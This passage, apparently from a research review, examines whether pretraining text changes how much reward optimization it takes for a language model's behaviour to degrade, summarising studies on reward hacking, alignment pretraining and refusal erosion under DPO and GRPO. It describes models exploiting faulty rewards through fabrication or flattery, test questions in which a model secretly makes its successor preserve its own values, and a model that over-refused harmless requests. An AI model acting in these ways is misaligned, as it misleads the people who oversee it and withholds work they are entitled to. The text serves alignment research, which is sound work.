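The variance depends on the starting model as well as on the reward model. To prove that this matters, Razin and colleagues construct two groups of starting models with equal average true reward, and a reward model that gives a high score to only one good response. One group writes that response fairly often and improves quickly. The other hardly ever writes it, so it can take arbitrarily long to improve. A second reward model, which favours a different good response, reverses the result. The proof assumes that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter, which isn't true of real language models.

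Their experiments show large differences in practice. Razin and colleagues trained several starting models against the same public reward models, with the same KL coefficient of 0.05 and two epochs of training, and used another reward model as the true reward. These are the results for one proxy, RM-Gemma-2B:

| Starting model | Reward variance | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B after SFT | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.108 |
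| Llama-3.2-1B after SFT | 0.644 | 0.898 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.101 |

With the same recipe, the Llama model after SFT gained more than twice as much true reward as the Instruct version. But both gained about 0.30 points of true reward per point of proxy reward, so a comparison at equal proxy gain might have found little difference. Pythia gained only 0.23 per point. The comparison is approximate because Razin and colleagues rescaled the rewards using each starting model's own responses. Reward variance also can't fully explain the differences in proxy gain, since Pythia's variance was not far below that of the Llama model after SFT, but its proxy gain was only about half as large.

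Training the slower base model for longer is a safer way to equalize the speeds than changing the rewards. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts rewards to increase their variance and so speed up training. In a matched design, this adjustment would give each base model a different reward, which would defeat the purpose of matching.

A response's initial probability can matter even more in a short run than at the optimum. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to change how often models produced a film quotation, then rewarded them only for producing it exactly. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.48% to 10.0% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 14.04% to 98.7% in a copy first fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often. A copy trained to avoid the quotation stayed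 at 0.00% in a test of 10,000 samples because it never wrote the quotation and so never earned the reward.

If exploits work like the quotation, a good prior protects a model better than the formula for λ* implies. But the protection shrank when Clay and colleagues also rewarded partial success. With a reward for text close to the quotation, the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, a larger model rose from 3.92% to 10.2% when the reward depended on the final answer, but to 92.2% when correct intermediate steps also earned credit. A reward model may well score slight flattery above none and strong flattery above slight, and a base model that almost never flatters strongly could then learn to do so in stages.

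Clay and colleagues also found that training with an uninformative reward can improve one base and make another worse. When trained with random rewards on a hundred mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics, while a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics. A matched design should therefore include a random-reward run for each base. If a base also gets worse in that run, its decline under the real reward isn't evidence that it exploited the reward's errors.

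### Matching with best-of-n

Best-of-n avoids differences in training speed because it doesn't train the model. In the three-answer example, the exploiting answer has the highest proxy reward, so best-of-n picks it whenever it appears among the n samples. If the reference model gives that answer with probability p, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At n = 1,000, best-of-n picks the exploiting answer 63% of the time with base K and 0.1% of the time with base M. The true value of best-of-n falls back to the reference model's level at about 70 samples for K and about 69,000 for M. The permissible number of samples is thus about a thousand times larger for M, but λ* is only about twice as large because the distance that best-of-n moves a model grows with the logarithm of n.

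Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so the scale of the reward has no effect. This makes using the same n an especially clean way to match optimization across base models. But best-of-n can't measure the effect of a reward error's size, since a fabrication with a score of 1.01 would win as reliably as one with a score of 3. It also can't test whether a model would reach an exploit in stages, because the model isn't trained during best-of-n.

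Equal n doesn't guarantee equal KL divergence, either. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the usual formula for this divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. If a model gives only two answers, equally often, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats for both bases in the example, but the actual divergences are 3.9 nats for K and 0.5 for M.

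The formula is nearly exact when every response is very unlikely, as is common with long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. They also propose an estimate based on the reference model's probability for the chosen response, which an experimenter could use to check how far each base model has actually moved.

Best-of-n also deteriorates outside the invented example. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applied one reward model to several starting models on school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. They also prove that the best achievable result depends on the starting model's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to good responses, and on the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's own responses. In the three-answer example,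 both bases cover honest answers equally well and use the same reward model. But the average squared error is 0.064 for K and 0.000064 for M, because K's reference model writes the one misjudged answer a thousand times as often.

### Threats to the comparison

Changing the pretraining text may change a model's abilities along with its habits. A base trained on bluffing may know less, and a more capable base may find an exploit sooner. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained early checkpoints with reinforcement learning and found that the composition of the pretraining data, more than model size, determined whether the training succeeded. How often a base could solve a problem within several attempts also predicted how well reinforcement learning would work. Before optimizing any of the bases, the experimenter should therefore compare them on ordinary tests of ability and on how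 often they find a good answer in several attempts. Another control is a base whose replacement text is unusual in a harmless way, such as its subject matter. If that base also breaks down early, the cause may be unfamiliar text rather than bad habits learned in pretraining.

The reward model is another source of bias if its training responses all came from one base. Razin and colleagues trained reward models for Pythia-2.8B on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A reward model trained entirely on Pythia's responses correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs of Pythia's responses and 63.0% of pairs from the dataset. One trained entirely on the dataset correctly ranked 58.7% of the Pythia pairs and 76.2% of the dataset pairs. In a matched design, a reward model trained only on K's responses might work well for K and poorly for M, making K look safer than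 it is. Training one reward model on equal numbers of responses from every base reduces this problem.

The reward model should still give any particular response the same score regardless of which model wrote it. Adjusting the reward model until its average error was equal for every base would be a mistake. In the three-answer example, the entire difference in error comes from how often the reference models fabricate, so equalizing the error would require a different reward for each base and would remove the effect under study.

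SFT can erase the difference between bases before reinforcement learning begins. If thousands of honest example responses reduced the thousandfold difference between K and M to a twofold one, their λ* values would differ by only 0.35, and the experiment would probably find no effect. That result would apply to this SFT and would be little evidence of what pretraining can do. Razin and colleagues saw SFT reduce the differences in reward variance between reward models. When they fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the dataset used for the reward models, its responses became more like those in the dataset. The reward models trained on different mixtures then had more similar reward variances, and the correlation between variance and proxy gain fell from 0.94 to 0.66.

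The experimenter should therefore use a small amount of SFT and measure each model's bad habits before and after it. Sampling alone is a poor way to measure very rare habits. To show with 95% confidence that a model fabricates in fewer than one in a million responses, the experimenter would need about three million responses with no fabrications. A check that takes less compute is to write a number of exploiting responses and calculate the probability that each model gives them, although this misses exploits nobody has thought of. Training some models without SFT would also help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that skipping SFT often works as well on school mathematics as the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and that the loss of general abilities commonly blamed on reinforcement learning came largely from the SFT before it. It is less certain that a base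 model without SFT would respond coherently enough for ordinary RLHF.

### Comparing whole curves

Comparing bases at a single level of optimization can make the choice of base seem irrelevant or decisive, depending on the level. In the example, the true values of K and M differ by about 0.06 at β = 1, by almost 5 at β = 0.25 and by about 0.4 at β = 0.125, where both have broken down. The experimenter should plot true reward for each base from no optimization to well past the point where the best base begins to deteriorate. The main plot should have the KL coefficient on a common reward scale, or n for best-of-n, on the horizontal axis. Further plots against KL divergence and proxy reward would show how the models reached those results.

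The experimenter should also record the change from each reference model's starting point, because a base that starts higher may finish higher even if optimization harms it as much as the others. Change can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that starts near the maximum has little room to improve. Breakdown points avoid both problems if there are enough levels and seeds to locate them. If the experimenter has measured how common the exploits were after SFT, the formula for λ* also predicts roughly how far apart the bases' overtaking points will be.

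The table below shows the results to expect if prior anchoring were the whole explanation within the tested range, if weak optimization were, and if the two interacted as they do in the three-answer example. "Better" and "worse" describe the habits in the base models' pretraining text. All comparisons are at equal β on a common reward scale, or at equal n.

| Measurement | Prior anchoring alone | Weak optimization alone | Interaction |
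|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before optimization | Better bases behave better | Bases may differ | Bases may differ, perhaps only in rare responses |
| Change under light optimization | Worse bases may already deteriorate | Similar for all bases | Similar for all bases |
| Change under strong optimization | Better bases hold up, worse ones deteriorate | All bases deteriorate by similar amounts | Worse bases deteriorate more, until the better ones also break down |
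| Breakdown point | Only worse bases reach one | Nearly the same for all bases | Later for better bases, by an amount that depends on the prior odds and the reward error |
| Effect of a more accurate reward model | Small for better bases | Delays breakdown equally for all bases | Delays breakdown for all bases, and by more for better ones |

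## What happened when different base models received the same post-training?

Of the several studies that gave different base models the same post-training, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a matched design. Its base models differed almost only in their training text about AI, and each received the same SFT and DPO. Much of the difference between the base models remained afterward. But the post-training had only one setting and no reward model, so the experiment can't show whether a better base would withstand more optimization of a faulty reward.

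### Four base models that differ in their text about AI

Each of the four main models has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The unfiltered model was trained on web text that still included documents about AI. For the filtered model, Tice and colleagues used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI or about hostile non-human intelligences. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining text.

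The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total text. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, all about an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in the documents for the misalignment-added model, while in those for the alignment-added model it behaves well, often after considering the bad option.

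Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-choice questions from texts on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it preserve the model's own values. The synthetic documents described the scenarios in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

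On the article questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, the filtered one 31%, the one with added misalignment examples 51%, and the one with added alignment examples 9%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. The alignment examples therefore reduced misaligned answers even in scenarios that no document had covered, where the misalignment examples made no difference. Adding alignment examples also reduced misaligned answers much more than removing text about AI did.

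It is less clear whether the documents gave the model a better character in the sense of the persona selection model. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it helped much less. They suggest the main synthetic documents may have worked so well because they resembled the test questions. The documents also made little difference to the model's answers on a questionnaire about general personality traits such as agreeableness. A base model can evidently learn how an AI should act in a certain kind of dilemma without changing much in other ways.

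### The same SFT and DPO

Tice and colleagues then trained every model for two passes over 2.15 million example conversations and one pass over about 260,000 preference pairs. The learning rates and the DPO coefficient were the same for all models. They followed the recipe of OLMo 3, an open language model, but left out its reinforcement learning stage.

The researchers gave the same post-training to four more models, which had been trained on only about a tenth as much synthetic text, either during midtraining or in a final billion tokens after it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the article questions. After post-training, the researchers tested each model with several system prompts, and the table includes two of them. One described the model only as an AI assistant, and the other described it as helpful, honest and harmless (HHH).

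| Change to the pretraining text | Base model | After, "AI assistant" | After, HHH | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 | 0.86 |
| Text about AI removed (filtered) | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 1.02 |
| Misalignment added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 | 0.35 |
| Misalignment added in midtraining | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 | 0.43 |
| Misalignment added after midtraining | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 0.33 |
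| Alignment added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Alignment added in midtraining | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| Alignment added after midtraining | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 18 |

After the same post-training, the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AIs throughout chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time with the HHH prompt, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unfiltered data. Adding such documents only at the end of pretraining worked about as well as adding ten times as many throughout.

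Tice and colleagues don't report the KL divergence between each model before and after post-training, so the only evidence of how much post-training changed each model is the change in its answers. The last column of the table gives the odds of a misaligned answer after post-training, with the "AI assistant" prompt, divided by the odds in the base model. If post-training were the Bayesian update that Korbak and colleagues describe, with one reward and one coefficient for all the models, it would multiply the odds on any given question by the same factor for every model. The actual factors range from about a third to about 18.

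Some of this spread has ordinary causes. The rates are averages over thousands of questions, and the prompts for the base models had slightly different wording. SFT also trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples rather than tilting it by a reward. This imitation pulls every model towards the same behaviour and moves those furthest from it the most. A straight line fitted to the eight pairs of rates has a slope of about 0.46, so a difference of ten percentage points between two base models typically shrank to about five.

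The alignment-added models got worse during post-training, at least with the "AI assistant" prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the post-training data and the test. The safety examples in that data were mostly about refusing harmful requests from users, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

This mismatch limits what we can learn about the two explanations from the experiment. As far as anyone can tell, the post-training data gave the models no particular incentive to choose the misaligned answers, so there was no faulty reward for stronger optimization to exploit. The base models' tendencies persisted, which shows that the prior matters. But a supporter of weak optimization would expect the same result, since light training leaves much of a model's earlier behaviour in place.

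Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because pretraining and post-training one took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars therefore reflect differences between prompts rather than between training runs. The base models also differed somewhat in ability. After post-training, the average score on seven ability tests was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.45 for the alignment-added model and 0.46 for the misalignment-added model. Ability is thus unlikely to explain the difference between the last two, but it could have contributed a little to their differences from the unfiltered model.

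### Why did more bad text lead to better behaviour?

The misalignment-added model ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Simple prior anchoring predicts the opposite order, so this is the hardest result for that account to explain. With the HHH prompt, the misalignment-added model chose the misaligned answer on 21% of the article questions, against 34% for the unfiltered model. On the textbook questions the rates were 15% and 31%, so the result doesn't depend on scenarios that the synthetic documents covered.

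Tice and colleagues suggest that training a model on text about bad behaviour early on makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They take the idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The proportion of 4chan text ranged from none to 25%, with two training runs at each proportion.

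The base models wrote more toxic text as the proportion of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose. Li and colleagues then found directions in the models' internal activity that separated toxic from harmless text, and steered the models by shifting that activity towards the harmless side while the models wrote. The steered models became less toxic as the proportion rose, up to a point, and then more toxic.

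Their explanation is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, the entanglement of that feature is

max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

over all other features j. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is perpendicular to all the others, so changing it leaves them alone. An entanglement of 1 means that it lies on the same line as another feature. In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, the entanglement of rare features fell as the amount of training data about them increased. If toxic text is rare in pretraining, then, the direction for toxicity may overlap with directions for unrelated things, and pushing hard against it would damage those too. As this would predict, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly but reliably better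 in the model with the most 4chan text.

Li and colleagues tested three strengths of steering on every base model. The cleanest pretraining text looked best without steering, but a mixture looked best with it, so testing only one condition would have hidden how the best choice of text depended on steering. But steering doesn't optimize a reward, and Li and colleagues fitted the directions separately to each model, so equal strength may not mean an equal change in behaviour.

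The idea only partly explains Tice and colleagues' result. With the "AI assistant" prompt, post-training reduced misaligned answers by 20 to 26 percentage points in all three misalignment-added models, but by only 4 in the unfiltered model. This would be expected if the added documents had made misaligned behaviour easier to target, but high rates would also fall the most if post-training moved all the models towards the same behaviour. The two models trained on the added documents late still gave more misaligned answers than the unfiltered model, at 42% and 43% with the HHH prompt, mainly because they had started at 67% and 74%.

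Midtraining partly explains why the base model trained on about ten times as many of these documents started at only 51%. The model's rate of misaligned answers dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their setup that would account for the drop. Some of the improvement therefore came before post-training began and can't be due to DPO or SFT.

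These results are consistent with prior anchoring, since a model's prior depends on how it learned from its text as well as on what the text contained. When the bad text came late, the base models behaved worse and remained worse after post-training. The results also show that an experimenter has to measure base models' behaviour to rank them, because reading their training data isn't enough.

### Further training after DPO

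Tice and colleagues continued training some of their post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models generally kept the rates of misaligned answers they had reached by the end of post-training. If post-training had only covered up the base models' tendencies, one might have expected those tendencies to return.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, using the same method for each. Like training on insecure code, this can make a model express harmful views in unrelated conversations. It did so in all four models with every dataset, and no model was consistently more resistant. The alignment-added model had started with by far the lowest rate of misaligned answers, so this result is some evidence against prior anchoring.

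There are two reasons not to treat this evidence as decisive. First, the experiment tested only one strength of fine-tuning, which may have been enough to overwhelm every base model, as the strongest optimization did to both K and M in the three-answer example. Second, it used supervised training, in which the experimenter supplies the bad responses, so the model trains on them however rarely it would have written them itself. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, so a base model that rarely writes bad ones has some protection against learning them.

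### Other curated base models

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) conditioned pretraining on scores that stood in for human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of about 100 million parameters trained this way wrote less toxic text than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning. This work compared different stages at which to introduce preferences and didn't test how well different base models withstand the same reinforcement learning.

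Maini and colleagues made much larger changes to the text. They scored web pages for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to include an explanation of the danger or the history. In one rewrite, a description of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They added a marker to harmful passages so that a search procedure could later steer the model away from text likely to contain it.

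They report that their approach reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused more harmless requests. The approach combined several measures, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a more decent prior. The refusal dialogues in particular are much like SFT examples placed earlier in training, so they train the model in the behaviour that the safety tests measure before SFT begins.

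A model can also learn to associate the marker with harmful text during fine-tuning, but Maini and colleagues found that this association failed after further fine-tuning on harmless data. The association lasted longer when the model learned it during pretraining. This suggests that the stage at which a model learns something affects how well it survives later training, but none of their comparisons varied how hard the models optimized a reward.

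Intervening late in pretraining takes less compute. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) cites a midtraining method in which synthetic documents about desired behaviour changed how later alignment training generalized. It also tests whether the last text seen in pretraining affects how much DPO or reinforcement learning erodes refusals.

### Two model families with the same feedback

Few experiments comparing base models have used a reward model and PPO, as RLHF usually does. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, did so in half of their runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm. Each run had one pass of SFT on the preferred responses and one pass of preference training, and all the PPO runs used the same reward model.

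The researchers wanted to know how the models balance honesty against kindness. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The model chooses from eight replies, such as "terrible" and "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted a model from cognitive science, in which a speaker chooses each reply with a probability proportional to exp(α · U), where α measures how consistently the speaker chooses the best reply and

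U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre.

U_inf is high when the reply conveys the true rating, and U_soc is high when it makes the listener think well of the cake. U_pre is high when the reply makes the speaker appear to have a particular balance between honesty and kindness, described by a parameter φ that runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The results of interest are the three weights ω and the value of φ.

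With both datasets and both algorithms, the Qwen models gave more weight to conveying the truth and less to appearances than the Llama models did. Models trained on UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated judgements of how well responses follow instructions, put more weight on information than those trained on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model may have had a larger effect than the dataset or the algorithm. They describe these patterns qualitatively, and their caution is appropriate.

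One of their results suggests the opposite. With PPO, φ ended up near 0.7 for both models and both datasets, whereas with DPO it came close to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. On this measure, reinforcement learning nearly erased the difference between the starting models, as one would expect if the reward mattered more than the prior. This is only one of several measures, but it is a reason to be careful about applying DPO results to RLHF.

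Pretrained priors are also not the only possible explanation for the differences between Qwen and Llama. The two have different sizes and tokenizers, and Qwen's pretraining included large amounts of synthetic text, especially about mathematics. More importantly, both are instruction-tuned models rather than base models in the sense used here, so their developers had already given them different post-training. If a Qwen model is franker about a bad cake, the cause could be its pretraining text, its developers' choice of examples or an earlier round of preference training. The reward model could also score one family's responses more highly or, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, make one family learn faster.

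Murthy and colleagues measured the models at regular intervals during preference training and found that most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter. There is no right answer to how kind one should be about a cake, and the experiment had no separate measure of true reward, so the curves can't show when a model starts to exploit the reward model, or whether Qwen and Llama would start at different times.

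### Reference models that rarely give the desired answer

A low prior probability should make a good response hard to learn for the same reason it does an exploit. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied cases where the reference model almost never gives the answer that the reward favours. They focused on distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model tends to lose the larger model's rare outputs, and developers often use such a model as the starting point and reference for preference training.

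Most of their evidence comes from a toy problem in which a "response" is a point on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters of points. One reference model represents it with six clusters, and a distilled reference model has only three or four. If d is the distance from the centre of a target cluster, the reward is

10 · exp(−2d²).

Cha and Cho trained from both reference models with PPO, GRPO and DPO, varying the KL coefficient and the number of iterations and running each setting with 20 random seeds. Training from the six-cluster model and distilling afterwards almost always gave a higher reward than distilling first. More iterations didn't help the models that started from the distilled reference catch up, because their reward levelled off early.

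This is the only experiment discussed here that combined different reference models with reinforcement learning at several strengths. It supports anchoring by starting point, since the same reward and amount of training had different effects depending on what the starting model could already produce. But the distilled model also had fewer clusters, so its lower capacity may explain some of its failure. The reward was also exactly what the researchers wanted, so stronger optimization had no error to exploit.

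Cha and Cho then tested the idea on small language models. They either trained a 360-million-parameter model on preferences and then distilled it, or did the preference training on an already distilled 135-million-parameter model. The reward depended on the probability a third model assigned to each text. Preference training before distillation gave higher rewards with both PPO and DPO, on average over three seeds. But the models differed in size during preference training, so the result can't be credited entirely to the reference model's coverage of rare responses.

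Their theoretical explanation somewhat overstates the barrier. They point out that the KL penalty on a desirable response becomes infinite as its probability under the reference model approaches zero, but the penalty is finite for any response the reference model can actually give. Suppose the reference model gives a kind of response with a probability of one in a million, and that response receives a reward of 8.46, the highest possible in their language-model experiment, while all others receive zero. At their KL coefficient of 0.7, the odds of that kind of response at the optimum are 10⁻⁶ · exp(8.46/0.7), or about 0.18, a probability of about 15%. The more serious obstacle is that a model in training would almost never write such a response.

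They also argue that DPO barely learns from a preferred response that the reference model almost never gives. But DPO compares the trained model with the reference, and the two are the same at the start of training, so the learning signal starts at half its maximum strength however rare the response is. This signal fades only after training has greatly increased the odds of the preferred response, though a response that started out extremely rare may still be rare at that point.

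### An identical recipe and equal optimization

The table shows what each of these experiments kept equal. Cha and Cho appear twice because their two experiments had different designs.

| Experiment | Difference between starting models | Kept equal | Reinforcement learning? | Was optimization varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI | Data, number of passes, learning rates, DPO coefficient | No | No |
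| Li and colleagues | Proportion of 4chan text | Steering strength | No | Three steering strengths, but no reward |
| Maini and colleagues | Filtered, rewritten and marked text | No measure of reward optimization | No | No |
| Murthy and colleagues | Model family and earlier post-training | Feedback data, number of passes, reward model | In half the runs | Only through checkpoints of one pass |
| Cha and Cho, toy problem | Number of clusters | KL coefficient and iterations | Yes, and also DPO | Yes |
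| Cha and Cho, language models | Distillation and size | KL coefficient and rule for stopping | Yes, and also DPO | No |

Most of these experiments gave every starting model the same recipe, so one model may behave better at the end only because it learned faster. For example, the misalignment-added model of Tice and colleagues may have become better behaved than the unfiltered model because reading about bad AIs gave it a clearer idea of what to avoid, and so a better disposition once SFT had begun. Or it may just have learned faster from the same examples, in which case the unfiltered model might have caught up with more training. Tice and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because they measured both models only at the end of a fixed recipe. Measuring them at several points during SFT and DPO, and continuing training until the rates stopped changing, would help.

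Cha and Cho's language-model experiment has a different version of the problem. They stopped PPO when the reward was high but the responses were still varied, and they stopped DPO when the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses was largest. The same rule can stop two models after different numbers of steps. Stopping this way makes sense for getting the best model from each method, but it leaves out the part of the curve where optimization has gone too far, which is the part most needed to find breakdown points.

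None of these experiments combined curated pretraining text with a faulty reward and several levels of optimization. The models of Tice and colleagues would be a good place to start because they have been released, so the expensive pretraining wouldn't need to be repeated. An experimenter could give the four main base models the same light SFT, sample thousands of responses from each to open-ended versions of the test questions, and apply best-of-n with one imperfect reward model. If the alignment-added model kept behaving well at values of n where the unfiltered model's behavior had begun to deteriorate, that would be direct evidence that pretraining text can change how much optimization it takes for behavior to deteriorate.

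## Does the base model's influence survive as reinforcement learning grows?

The experiments with different base models used fairly light post-training. Developers have meanwhile put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, programming and other tasks that a program can check. If earlier models behaved well mainly because training barely optimized them, good behaviour should become harder to maintain as this training grows. If the pretrained model was the main reason, good behaviour should depend on how much of its influence remains after reinforcement learning.

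### How much a reward can teach

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares pretraining with reinforcement learning by how much information each gives the model. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but late in pretraining the model can already partly predict the next token, so each one adds only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a checkable task, the model writes a whole solution and then learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. Reasoning models in 2025 often used more than 10,000 tokens per solution, and long independent tasks may take a million. Ord estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

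A result carries a full bit of information on average only if the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits if the model succeeds one time in ten, and to 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

Suppose a developer splits compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, each token takes the same compute in both, and solutions are 10,000 tokens long. Reinforcement learning would then supply at most one part in 30,000 of the information. This seems to favour prior anchoring, since nearly everything the model learned would have come from pretraining.

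But the number of bits learned is a poor guide to behaviour. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is wording and facts irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the reward concerns the task the developer chose. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs only about ten bits to start solving it nine times in ten, because that is a 900-fold increase and log₂ 900 is 9.8. Reinforcement learning can therefore quickly improve a model that already succeeds sometimes, although it would be an impractical way to teach a model English.

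A few bits can also be enough to change a model's goals. If pretraining has taught a model to simulate a thousand characters, ten bits can single out any one of them. In the three-answer example, the model from base M fabricated once in a million answers, and about 20 rewards carrying one bit each could in principle overcome odds that low. Real training would need far more, because algorithms waste much of the information in a reward and because the model has to write a fabrication before any reward can favour it.

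Because rewards carry little information, reinforcement learning is unlikely to give a model a complicated new set of values from scratch, but it could still select a bad character that the model already learned from its pretraining text. Ord also warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that scores for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some information matters much more than the rest.

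*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives a different reason to expect the base model's influence to fade. It accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but notes that no base model's training text describes a real superintelligent AI. Much heavier reinforcement learning would force the model to extrapolate how its character would think with abilities that nobody in that text had. People's values develop through a different process, so the extrapolation might not produce values people would endorse. A commenter replied that motivations strengthened throughout training would mostly persist as the model grew more capable, and that a character who turned on people after gaining power would have been a bad one all along. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can test whether something in a small model's pretraining text still affects it after reinforcement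 learning.

### The last text before fine-tuning

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Cen Lu, Yung-Chen Tang and Andrea Cavallaro made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. The sources were educational web text, web text selected with a different filter, writing about norms and how AI models should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages, and synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of the drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which trained them to refuse harmful requests.

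After SFT, the web-text and safety-text models differed by only about a point on refusals, ability and following instructions. Across three sets of harmful requests, the web-text model refused 89.5% and the safety-text model 88.2%. The researchers then gave both models the same DPO training on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The web-text model's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model's by 24.0.

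They repeated the comparison with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and with another base model, Pythia-1B. They also trained the two OLMo models with GRPO on two arithmetic tasks: finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and solving Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows how far each model's refusal rate fell, in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds.

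| Further training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The safety-text model lost less in every case. The Pythia result deserves less weight because, after SFT, the safety-text version refused 79.6% of harmful requests, compared with 84.3% for the web-text version.

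Protection against DPO depended on the content of the final text. Mathematical pages and the other web text gave none. The writing about norms gave almost none overall, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. The safety-text model therefore probably wasn't just repeating phrases it had read. Synthetic educational text protected refusals on some tests, and after DPO that model's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety-text model's. It isn't clear why lessons written for students would help.

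The order of training also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, refusals fell by about 21 points on average over the three tests. With the safety text first, they fell by about 36 points, no better than for a model trained only on web text, so another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit. This counts against a version of prior anchoring in which all of a model's training text adds up to a stable character, because the protection here depended on what the model was trained on most recently.

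The protection also shrank when the model had trained on more text beforehand. It was 9.1 points for the copies made at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because it varied between seeds by more than 3 points. When the researchers shortened the final text for the 49-billion-token model, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. The effect seems to depend on the final text's share of the total, and 1% of a 10-trillion-token training run would be 100 billion tokens, far more than the 219 million tokens of safety text the researchers had.

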